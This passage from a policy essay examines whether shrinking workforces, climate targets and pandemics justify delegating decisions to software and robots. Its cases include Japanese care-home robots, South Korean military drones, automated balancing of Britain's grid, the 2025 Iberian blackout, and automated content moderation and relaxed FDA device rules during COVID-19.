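A shrinking workforce is relatively safe to predict because it depends mostly on births that have already happened, but it also depends on how many people take jobs. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell by several million between 2012 and 2024, yet the number of people in work rose from about 63 million to a record of nearly 68 million because more women and older people took jobs. A 2012 forecast based only on the population's age would have badly underestimated the 2024 workforce. The rise cannot continue indefinitely, and many of the new jobs were part-time, but it delayed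 the expected fall by more than a decade.

The claim that nothing else can fill the gap is the most political. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang count legal and political limits on immigration among the constraints that lead East Asian governments to AI, but governments set those limits. Japan had about 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, roughly three times as many as a decade earlier, and in the same year its cabinet set a ceiling of 820,000 people over five years for one class of skilled-worker visa. Singapore's government also chooses how many people to admit. It promises to refresh the population at "a measured and sustainable pace", according to gov.sg's official summary of the same rally, *National Day Rally 2026* (2026). A government may have good reasons for such limits, including the wishes of its voters, but it should then present machines as its preferred alternative to immigration,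 not as the only possibility left.

A better defence of this premise is that several ageing countries will be competing for the same migrants, as Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang point out, and that migrants grow old too. Immigration may therefore narrow the gap for a few decades without closing it.

A nursing home that raises pay may attract someone from a shop, but the country as a whole has no more workers than before. In this respect, the national argument for automation is stronger than the employer's. But higher pay does move people to the work that matters most, and it can persuade some who have left the workforce to return. In care, the Japanese state strongly influences wages because it sets the fees that homes receive. Oddly, the Government of Japan complains of labour shortages and stagnant wages in the same plan, although a shortage in the economist's sense should push wages up. It proposes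 to train "Advanced Essential Workers", who would earn more by using digital technology. That might work, but their pay rise would depend on the technology.

The third claim, that services must continue, is true of only some services. A country with fewer children needs fewer schools. A town whose population has halved could use machines to keep every bus route and water pipe running, or it could help residents move closer together and maintain fewer routes and pipes. Many Japanese cities have adopted plans of the second kind. This objection has limits, because old people may not want to leave their homes and the number who need care is still rising. But a government that starts with how to automate a service may never consider whether people still need it in its present form.

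The Japanese government's own estimates of how far machines can provide the services are modest. It projects that faster adoption of AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, by 0.2 percentage points. That would be valuable over many years, but it is small compared with the loss of 15 million working-age people. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang also note that AI cannot make up for income tax lost as workers retire. For example, a robot that carries meals in a public nursing home pays no tax to help fund it. Governments could tax profits or spending instead, though this would have some political drawbacks.

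### What robots have done in nursing homes

Elder care is the obvious place to test whether autonomous systems can make up for a shrinking workforce. Demand for it grows as the population ages, much of the work is physically hard, and Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.7 million care workers in fiscal 2040, 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022.

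*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), uses a 2017 survey of roughly 860 Japanese nursing homes. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a well-run home may find it easier to keep staff and to buy equipment. The paper therefore uses differences in subsidies between prefectures, Japan's regional governments. A generous subsidy makes a home more likely to buy a robot for reasons largely unrelated to how well it is run. The method fails if prefectures chose their subsidies because of local staffing problems, or helped homes in other ways at the same time.

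Homes with robots had roughly 3% to 8% more staff. The additional workers were mainly carers and nurses on flexible contracts, and homes with robots reported less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. This suggests that robots don't put carers out of work, but it weakens the case for robots as a response to population decline, which depends on homes looking after the same number of residents with fewer staff. Robots can ease one home's shortage by helping it keep staff, but some of those workers might otherwise have gone to another home.

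The anthropologist James Wright describes a less successful attempt in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on his fieldwork in a care home that was trying out three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a small humanoid that led exercise sessions. Carers had to wheel Hug from room to room and soon stopped using it, partly because it took time away from residents. Pepper needed a member of staff beside it to copy its movements and encourage people to join in. Paro was more popular, but staff had to supervise residents' use of it, and one resident became strongly attached to it. The robots created new work for staff, who had to move, clean, explain and supervise them. Wright also cites a 2019 national survey in which only about a tenth of care institutions had introduced any care robot.

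Wright's evidence comes from one home and from machines that are now almost a decade old, so it cannot show that care robots always fail. It does show how much work people do to make a robot useful, which a staff count would miss. The Cabinet Secretariat's remark that mobile robots still need intermittent help suggests that the problem persists.

More recent research by the same economists helps reconcile the two accounts. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) tracked which robots facilities used over time and for what purposes. Robot adoption was again associated with higher employment and better retention, most strongly for monitoring robots, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up. Carers spent more time on tasks that need human contact, and homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure sores. These are associations,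 and homes that were already improving may be more likely to buy sensors, but the findings suggest better care more than a smaller workforce.

A bed sensor does far less than a lifting robot, and formally a carer still decides whether to go to the room. But if the home stops its regular night rounds because it has sensors, a sensor's failure to raise an alarm in effect means that nobody will go. Homes have an incentive to rely on sensors in this way, because since April 2024 the government has let some private care homes that use monitoring equipment, and meet other conditions, employ 0.9 staff for every three residents instead of one. Even if every care provider in Japan could cut its staff by a tenth, which is far more than the rule allows, this would save about 270,000 workers in 2040, less than half of the additional number the ministry expects to need.

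Japanese officials do not expect robots to take over the most intimate care work soon. The tasks that Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists for care robots up to 2030 include recording data, serving and clearing meals, and tidying rooms. The list omits lifting, bathing and helping people to the toilet, which cause much of the physical strain that makes care jobs hard to fill.

### Soldiers

The population argument seems strongest for defence. An army cannot readily hire foreigners, and a state cannot give up defence as it might close a rural bus route. South Korea has conscription and one of the world's lowest birth rates. Its defence ministry reported in 2025 that the armed forces had shrunk from about 563,000 in 2019 to 450,000, some 50,000 below the number it considered adequate. The number of 20-year-old men had fallen by 30% over the same period, to about 230,000.

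The next decline in South Korea's supply of conscripts is already certain. The country recorded about 230,000 births in 2023, and the roughly 118,000 boys among them will turn 20 in 2043. If every man served 18 months, the current army term, a yearly cohort of 230,000 men would provide about 345,000 conscripts at a time, while a cohort of 118,000 would provide 177,000. These are upper limits, since some men are exempt.

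Yet some of the shortage results from policy choices, as with immigration. South Korea conscripts only men, and between 2018 and 2021 it shortened army service from 21 months to 18, even though the government knew cohorts would shrink. Restoring the longer term would add almost 30,000 conscripts even in 2043, but it would be unpopular and keep young people out of the civilian workforce, where they are also scarce. The defence ministry's Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of 2023 instead combines soldiers with unmanned systems, which are to move in stages from remote control to partial autonomy and then towards autonomous operation.

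Japan has no conscription, and in fiscal 2023 its Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted. Its defence budget for fiscal 2026 included about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a coastal defence system of unmanned aircraft, boats and submersibles that the defence ministry plans to have in place by March 2028. The Cabinet Secretariat's robotics strategy groups defence with care and waste disposal as essential work that is dangerous or exhausting and short of staff. The Secretariat plans much more research, trials by the armed forces and possibly larger purchases. But the tasks it has chosen for the next few years, none of which involves deciding to use force, are patrolling bases, searching for people after earthquakes, and storing, loading and carrying supplies.

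Both governments have said that people must remain involved in the use of force. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement. At a summit South Korea hosted that year, about 60 countries, including Japan, endorsed a non-binding document calling for appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force. The South Korean law that requires human supervision of high-impact AI exempts systems used only for defence or national security. "Meaningful" and "appropriate" also leave room for disagreement, because an officer who switches on a system and watches it choose targets is arguably involved, as is one who approves each target.

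A shortage of recruits probably isn't the main reason countries develop autonomous weapons. If it were, countries with plenty of soldiers would show much less interest in them, but China and the United States are both developing them. The timing in South Korea also suggests a response to the enemy's technology. The country's birth rate had already been very low for two decades when North Korean drones flew over the Seoul area in December 2022, and it created a drone operations command within nine months of that flight. Wong, speaking about the world in general, warned that cheap drones can now do serious damage to much more powerful forces. In its AI plan, the Government of Japan justifies military AI by the need for stronger defences and does not mention recruits.

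Fast attacks and a lack of recruits also lead to different degrees of delegation. An incoming swarm of drones may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, however many soldiers an army has. A lack of recruits doesn't create that time pressure, but it gives commanders a reason to have machines guard fences and move supplies, and to assign more drones to each operator. As the number of drones rises, the operator has less time to judge what any one of them is about to do, and may end up only watching a system that was designed to require human approval.

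## Climate targets and the control of electricity grids

Electricity control rooms also have more machines to direct every year, largely because of climate policy. Cutting emissions means replacing a small number of coal and gas power stations with many wind farms, solar panels and batteries, and replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric cars and heat pumps. The argument for delegation is that people cannot coordinate so many devices, so software will have to. Great Britain is a good place to test this argument because its government and grid operator have both published detailed accounts of what software does now and what it might do later.

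### How a control room balances supply and demand

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand second by second. If people use more power than the generators supply, the turbines slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. In *Volta programme*, Roya Ahmadi lists holding the frequency at 50 hertz (cycles per second) among the main tasks of the National Energy System Operator (NESO) control room in Britain.

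Most of the matching of supply to demand happens in advance, when the companies that sell electricity to homes buy it from generators based on forecasts. NESO's engineers then correct for errors in those forecasts. Suppose the wind drops and the grid is about to be 400 megawatts (MW) short. A gas power station offers to fill the gap for £95 per megawatt-hour, and a group of batteries offers to do it for £80. An engineer would normally choose the batteries, but they may be nearly empty, or on the wrong side of an overloaded line. Passing over a cheaper option is called a "skip", and NESO's *Skip rates* explains that constraints like these make some skips unavoidable.

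Balancing the electricity grid used to be easier. NESO's *Defining, measuring, and addressing skip rates* describes a time when there were fewer power stations, the weather hardly affected their output, and only 5% of the market needed rebalancing. More than 500 new units have joined the balancing market since April 2021, an increase of 55%. Renewables produced 52.1% of the UK's electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026).

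Each new kind of device adds its own decisions. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so engineers have more forecasting errors to correct. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the operator, puts the average error in day-ahead forecasts at about 800 MW in the first half of 2026, up from around 600 MW some years earlier. A battery can charge or discharge, but it soon runs out, so using it now rules out using it later. Heat pumps and electric cars add demand, some of which can wait a few hours.

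These devices are also small. One large gas power station could supply the missing 400 MW, but about 57,000 cars would have to stop charging to have the same effect, because a home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts. Households are already signing up. National Grid's *Flexibility Market Insights Report* (2025) counted 162,800 devices and other assets on one local network's platform, more than twice as many as a year before, and 90% of them were in homes.

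### The argument for letting software decide

The argument has three steps:

1. Climate targets require millions of small devices, many of which depend on the weather.
2. Coordinating them takes more decisions, and faster ones, than people can make.
3. Software must therefore make the decisions.

The UK's target of clean electricity by 2030 is unrelated to AI, but its government also hopes that British companies will sell AI for energy systems abroad.

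The first step is broadly true of Britain, although it depends on the choice of technology as well as on the target. Britain has chosen wind and solar power, and NESO estimated in late 2024 that battery capacity would have to grow from 5 gigawatts to more than 22 within about five years. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which are large and predictable and emit very little carbon. But even a country with many reactors needs electric cars and heating to meet its targets, and households adopt these one at a time.

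### What 200,000 instructions amount to

As evidence for the second step, the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) cites the control room's workload. It reports that the number of instructions NESO issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, but it does not give the period this figure covers. A total of 200,000 would mean about 139 instructions a minute if it covered a day, but about two every five minutes if it covered a year.

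The government's footnote cites NESO's report on skip rates, which includes the tenfold rise but neither the total nor the June 2025 date. The report appears to have come out at the end of 2024, too early to include a count for the following June. Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control room took over 200,000 actions during June 2026 alone. His date is a year later than the government's, so one of the two may be a mistake, or the count may already have reached that level by June 2025. In either case, 200,000 is a monthly figure. June has 43,200 minutes, so NESO sends about 4.6 instructions a minute, or one every 13 seconds.

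In December 2023, the month in which the government's comparison begins, NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that works out instructions for batteries and other small units. An engineer can send hundreds of these instructions with one command, so engineers do not make 4.6 separate decisions a minute. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% and the energy involved rose by 425%. The average instruction therefore moved little more than a third as much energy as before. Across all technologies, the energy that NESO moved to balance the grid grew by only 17% between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 financial years, pv magazine reported.

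NESO attributes the tenfold rise to both the new software and the larger number of units, and says engineers now have to send fewer instructions by hand. The software produced much of the increase, but the government presents the figure as a sign that the grid is becoming too complex to manage without new tools of this kind.

Skip rates are better evidence that people need help. The consultancy LCP Delta, which analysed the first seven months of 2024 for NESO, found that the control room passed over batteries about 80% of the time when they were the cheaper choice, compared with about half the time for all technologies. Engineers had to instruct units one by one, so they found it easier to call a big power station. The figures have since improved, although NESO has also changed how it measures them. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reported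 that the rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Dyke credits the new platform along with many other changes, including better data. NESO had also promised to train an additional team of engineers to work around the clock.

With the platform, software rather than the engineer now in effect chooses which batteries to use. An engineer who sends several hundred instructions at once formally approves them all but cannot consider each one.

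### The UK government's scenario of a grid that runs itself

Much of the government's document is about barriers to using existing AI, such as poor data and unclear regulation. It then describes a more distant future in which the energy system "largely runs itself". Officials call this a deliberately stretching scenario, and neither predict nor recommend it.

In this future, every asset on the grid would have its own AI agent, and the agents would coordinate continuously. Today an engineer may order a wind farm to reduce its output because a line is overloaded. The agents for wind farms, batteries and consumers would instead rearrange supply and demand before the overload happened. A battery's agent would decide when to charge based on prices, grid frequency and local conditions, and would coordinate with neighbouring agents to avoid overloading a substation. Software would also continually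 reassess where the country needs new lines and adjust its forecasts after unusual weather. People would set the goals and limits and monitor the results.

Control of the grid would then depend more on how engineers had designed the system than on who formally held authority over it. If hundreds of agents responded to the same signal and caused an unusual electricity price in one town, investigators could not trace it to any single decision. A routine software update could slightly change how batteries behave across a region, and regulators, who are used to judging one visible change at a time, might not notice.

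The first risk that officials list is the loss of meaningful human oversight. They imagine a control-room operator who is formally responsible for the security of the network but cannot scrutinise the decisions of an AI system that processes thousands of variables per second. Even with time to think, the operator would have less information about the grid than the AI. Requiring approval for each decision would not help much, because the operator could catch obvious mistakes but would have to take the rest on trust. Officials suggest handing over responsibility to such systems in stages and first running them in "shadow" mode, in which the software makes decisions that nobody carries out.

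The other risks have more to do with institutions. Private companies may adopt AI faster than cautious network operators, and a firm that controls many customers' devices could then influence a local market in ways the network operator cannot see. If NESO and the major generators relied on the same cloud provider, one failure could affect them all. Liability for an accident is harder to establish when many systems interact. Software might also favour districts with plenty of smart meters and neglect others, without anyone intending it. Engineers who rarely intervene may lose the ability to do so. That would undermine one of the government's own safeguards, the option of returning to a less autonomous mode, because somebody has to know how to run the grid that way.

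Officials openly acknowledge these dangers, but they treat the sector's adoption of AI as certain and ask only whether government will shape it. They don't address how much authority the AI should have. They estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5% of the total from energy, if industry, transport and buildings everywhere adopted applications that already exist. Even if this is right, it is no reason to build a grid that runs itself. The government asked the public how to "stage autonomy safely" in a consultation that closed in November 2026, and promised a strategy afterwards.

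### What software does on grids today

In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Lucy Yu (2026), the government's adviser on AI in energy, expects software to eventually carry out some grid operations by itself within set limits. She writes that this kind of autonomy, like two related changes in how grids work, is "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today", though she presumably does not mean older automation such as protective relays. Her plan draws on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews.

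Forecasting is the clearest success so far. According to Yu's later review, as reported by Xinhua, the British company Open Climate Fix halved the errors in NESO's solar forecasts by combining satellite images, weather forecasts and live readings, which saves £30 million a year in reserve power. Overall errors could still grow, as Watt-Logic found they have, because solar power is only one source of error and there is much more solar power than before.

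Much of the rest is still at the planning stage. NESO's *Volta* describes the "heavily manual" 47-step process engineers use to schedule power stations up to a day ahead, and proposes to find out whether an AI adviser could recommend schedules and test scenarios. In a presentation on the wider Volta programme, Woodhouse (2026) lists optimisers that look ahead over several periods and decision-support tools for engineers. NESO's *The Volta programme* explains that NESO is working on control-room AI with Tapestry, a project at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

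| Task | Today | Proposed or imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Software predicts, and engineers use the prediction | Software estimates how likely various outcomes are |
| Instructing batteries and small units | Software chooses, and an engineer sends the batch | Linked optimisers cover the whole system |
| Scheduling power stations | Engineers decide, largely by hand | AI recommends and engineers decide |
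| Charging electric cars | Software picks the time within the owner's limits | Agents coordinate with the grid and each other |
| Relieving overloaded lines | Engineers order changes in output | Agents prevent the overload |

Car charging is the most delegated task in the table, because nobody approves when each car starts charging. For a single car, it is also one of the easiest to delegate safely, since a mistake might leave one driver with a half-empty battery, whereas a control-room mistake could affect everyone. Mistakes matter more when the same software controls a hundred thousand cars.

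Grid operators elsewhere are similarly cautious. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators said they used AI to plan and manage their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. They preferred software that advises and were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions. CSIS found that even the most mature applications in the United States had not spread much beyond pilot projects.

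### Other ways to coordinate devices

Governments and grid operators can coordinate many devices without giving AI authority over them. Fixed rules work especially well where speed matters. When a grid's frequency falls, many power stations and batteries automatically add power, long before an engineer could react. Engineers set in advance how much each should add for a given drop.

Prices can coordinate electricity use without any contact between customers and the control room. British households with storage heaters have bought cheaper electricity at night since the 1970s, and they need only a simple timer to do so. But a price change can also cause a sudden jump in demand, for example if 100,000 cars all start charging at midnight because the price falls. To prevent this, British rules make home chargers wait for a random period, normally up to ten minutes, before they start.

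Some problems are harder to solve with prices. On a windy day, the lines out of Scotland may be full, so NESO pays a battery there not to export power. The battery's owner still sees an attractive national price, tries to export again in the next half-hour, and has to be paid again. Accepting the cheapest offer each time can therefore raise the total cost for the day. Engineers sometimes choose a more expensive offer to avoid this, which NESO's statistics count as a skip. A program designed only to minimise skips would make the wrong choice in these cases. The solutions NESO is considering include a fixed limit on how many times a battery may charge and discharge while the lines are full.

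More transmission lines would make many of these decisions unnecessary. Balancing the British grid cost £2.7 billion in 2024–25, and pv magazine reported that congestion accounted for £1.7 billion of that. But lines take years to build, and part of the congestion arose because NESO had to take Scottish lines out of service to upgrade them. More storage gives engineers more time, since a full battery can cover a shortfall while they start a power station. However, it does not reduce the number of decisions, and batteries account for much of the growth in instructions.

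The UK government hopes better software will allow the country to build fewer power lines and power stations. A grid with less spare capacity would be cheaper to build, but its operators would depend more on the software and find it harder to switch off.

Even with these alternatives, grids need software to compare the possible combinations of several hundred batteries, which an engineer cannot do. But the third step of the argument is too strong, because rules can handle the fastest decisions and prices can handle many of the smallest, leaving fewer for AI. For some of those, such as the next day's schedule, people have enough time to consider an AI's advice.

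### Whether automation would have prevented the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. People were still operating important equipment by hand. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from the German news site heise, concludes from the official findings that automation must replace manual intervention, but the findings support a narrower conclusion.

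The blackout began with a voltage problem, whereas the British examples above mostly concern frequency. Voltage is like the pressure in a water pipe and differs from place to place. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Large coils called shunt reactors do this when operators connect them, and power stations can do it too.

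Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a timeline. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth between regions. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. The voltage rose quickly from 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to prevent damage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The lines to France disconnected 24 seconds after the Granada failure.

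No operator could have diagnosed and corrected the problem in 24 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, shows that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and could not reconnect them by hand in time. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically. Its simulations also showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

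Automatic switching is an established technique. EPRI, an American research institute, reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that the French operator uses it on about half of its comparable equipment. During a long fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse. Similar equipment in Spain would probably have helped, though perhaps not enough. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that reactors, as static devices, cannot make up for power stations that fail to make the continuous adjustments the regulations require.

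None of this requires AI. A controller that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level follows a fixed rule, like a thermostat. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already deployable.

Automatic equipment also helped to cause the collapse. Spanish wind and solar farms kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when output fell they absorbed less, just as the voltage was rising. They did this because of the rules at the time, which industry associations pointed out did not legally allow renewables to take part in voltage control (Strategic Energy, 2025). Some generators disconnected automatically at lower voltages than they should have. The final safeguard, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, and EPRI notes that cutting demand can push the voltage even higher.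 More automation with the same settings could have made the blackout happen faster.

People also had time to act earlier. EPRI found that a generator had dropped out the night before without being replaced, and that fewer power stations capable of controlling voltage were scheduled than on any other day in 2025. In recorded calls, operators discussed a shortage of these stations in the south and said the market's cheapest-first order made it harder to get more. It is unclear whether they thought they had the authority to override that order. Instead, they made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. EPRI's findings call for some caution because Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in the dispute, paid for its review. Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*,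 2026). But a Spanish government inquiry also found planning failures and too little capacity to control voltage (Giorgi, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, 2025).

An AI adviser might have warned the operators in time. Yu proposes training AI on simulations of rare events, including this blackout, to create the equivalent of the world's most experienced operator. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind before April 2025, so a system trained on past events would have had no example to learn from. Simulations could have provided one only if they had reproduced the behaviour of rooftop solar panels, many of which operators could not see. pv magazine reported that operators also lacked a simpler tool, a live display of the difference between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying.

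The chair of ENTSO-E's board told Reuters that doubling Spain's connections to other countries would not have stopped the Iberian blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*.

### Buildings and transport

Evidence that climate policy leads to delegation is weaker outside the grid. Trials by Luo and colleagues showed that software can save energy by controlling heating and cooling in buildings, but owners have other reasons to use it, because it also saves them money and work. CSIS cites an estimate that AI could cut energy use in the three most energy-intensive sectors of the US economy by about 4.5% in 2035. That estimate assumes everyone adopts the technology, and it is not evidence that emissions targets have led anyone to hand over control.

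In transport, climate policy mostly changes what powers a vehicle. It gives people a reason to let software decide when a car charges, but no strong reason to let software steer. An electric bus needs a driver as much as a diesel one does. When Singapore's prime minister argued for driverless buses, his reason was that drivers were hard to find.

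## Pandemics: machines as a way to avoid contact and act in an emergency

Fear of infection is another reason to do without a bus driver, who can catch a disease from passengers or pass one on to them. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, governments and firms had to keep people apart at a few days' notice, and some let software make decisions that their staff had been making. Many of these arrangements lasted only months, so researchers can compare what happened before, during and after them.

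### Contact, absence and speed

Supporters of using machines in a pandemic often make three arguments without distinguishing them: that machines do not catch or spread disease, that they keep working when staff are absent, and that they can detect or respond to an outbreak sooner than people can.

Avoiding contact matters most in work that people have to do side by side. At the five largest American meat-packing companies, at least 59,000 workers caught COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic. But, as with other dangers, keeping a distance is enough to protect workers, and machines don't have to replace them. A nurse can read a patient's heart rate on a screen in another room, and most office workers could work from home on a laptop.

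Staff absence during a pandemic resembles a labour shortage, but it is sudden and usually brief. Higher pay doesn't help, because people who are ill or isolating cannot come in. Few employers can buy and install a machine in time, so the ones that can automate within days are mostly those that already have a system and have been keeping people in charge of it.

Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. Most of the delay in responding to COVID-19 came after the outbreak had been detected. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. ProMED, a network run by human experts, published a more detailed notice about half an hour later. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency a month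 later, and many governments did not restrict contact until March. Software that spotted the outbreak weeks earlier might have made a real difference, but none is known to have done so.

A government can spend less time deliberating by letting a fixed threshold trigger its response. Germany did this without AI in April 2021, with a law that imposed restrictions, including a night curfew, on any district where the weekly total of new cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row.

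### Moderation without moderators

Social media companies were among the employers that already had a system. Before the pandemic, YouTube's software looked for videos that might break the site's rules and sent them to human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

When YouTube sent its reviewers home, it let software remove many videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some would be harmless. Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In total, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*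 (2020). The company said this was more than double the previous quarter's figure.

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March and relied more on software, but its results were mixed.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: appeals against removals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech (items) | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
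| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury (items) | 1.7 million | 911,000 |

The YouTube figures, from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, mean that about 50% of appeals succeeded, up from 25% in the earlier quarter. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, probably by the people with the best cases, so less than half of all removals may have been mistakes. But this was presumably also who appealed in the earlier quarter, so the higher success rate is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without reviewers.

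YouTube also limited the harm from mistaken removals. It stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, so that a person could restore a video that had been wrongly removed.

Facebook's mistakes are harder to measure, because it could not always offer appeals. Gizmodo reported that appeals fell to nearly zero in every category. Users could still tell the company that they disagreed, and Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, says in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that it reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. But without a normal appeals process, nobody outside the company could tell how many of the 22.5 million hate speech decisions were wrong. Rosen attributed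 the increase in these decisions to better detection in English and the expansion of automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, so the pandemic was not the only cause.

The fall in action on suicide and self-injury was more directly connected to the missing staff, because Facebook relied heavily on people to review this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it. But the absence of reviewers cannot explain the whole decline. Gizmodo Australia (2020) gives a figure of 5 million for the last quarter of 2019, so most of the fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until the last few weeks.

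The two companies' experience shows why software that depends on human judgement can only partly keep working when staff are absent. YouTube's reviewers had been correcting the software and supplying the examples from which it learned. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that because automated tools constantly misread the context of what people say, moderators must supervise them and users must be able to contest removals.

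Both companies brought human reviewers back. By August, Facebook had many reviewers working online from home and a smaller number in offices, so remote work had solved much of the original problem. YouTube gave more decisions back to human moderators in September, and its removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter. Facebook kept using software to decide which posts reviewers should see first. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, Rosen credited investment in AI with finding and removing more hate speech before users reported it. The emergency probably sped up a change Facebook was already making, but it did not make human reviewers unnecessary.

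### Relaxed rules for medical software

YouTube could rely more on its software without anyone's permission, but makers of medical devices normally can't, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear many devices, including some software, before they go on sale. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer files a "510(k)" notification to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change to a cleared device can require a new notification.

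In March and April 2020, the FDA announced that it would not enforce its requirement for prior review of certain device changes during the emergency. *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the policy on medical imaging allowed companies to make scanners portable. They could also change image analysis software to measure the lungs, identify signs of COVID-19 or help monitor patients, provided that the change did not create an undue risk. Manufacturers judged that risk themselves.

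A separate policy covered devices that monitor patients without entering the body, such as heart monitors and electronic stethoscopes. A company could adapt a hospital device for use at home, or add a wireless connection so that staff could read it from a distance.

Both policies changed how much assurance the FDA required before sale, but neither gave software the authority to treat anyone. Doctors and nurses still made the decisions, using the software's results. However, a doctor who relies on software to find a shadow on a scan is more exposed to its errors when no regulator has checked it.

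The two policies ended differently. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) kept the imaging policy in effect until 7 November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency expired on 11 May. This gave manufacturers time to apply for normal clearance or withdraw their products.

In *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring* (2023), the FDA removed the monitoring policy's expiry date, explaining that its experience since 2020 justified keeping the policy. But it kept the exemption narrow, mainly allowing devices to send readings to a person somewhere else. A company still generally needs clearance to add remote control, new alarms or new kinds of measurement, or to change the algorithm that turns sensor readings into a measurement. The FDA also took thermometers and oximeters, which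 measure oxygen in the blood, off the list of covered devices.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, had tried to go much further. In May 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to consider which emergency waivers would help the economy recover if they became permanent. HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, published five days before he left office in January 2021, cited that order and proposed to make the FDA's pandemic waiver of the 510(k) requirement permanent for 84 types of device. They included some home ventilators and, as the American College of Radiology (2021) pointed out, software that detects abnormalities on chest X-rays or decides which scans need urgent attention.

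HHS had a serious argument that review was not worth its cost. It cited a survey in which companies spent an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to market, including $24 million on work connected with the FDA. Such costs can keep out useful products and new competitors, and they would be unjustified if review added no safety. To judge whether it did, HHS counted reports of harm in an FDA database over ten years, including the first months of the waivers, and found few or none for many of the devices.

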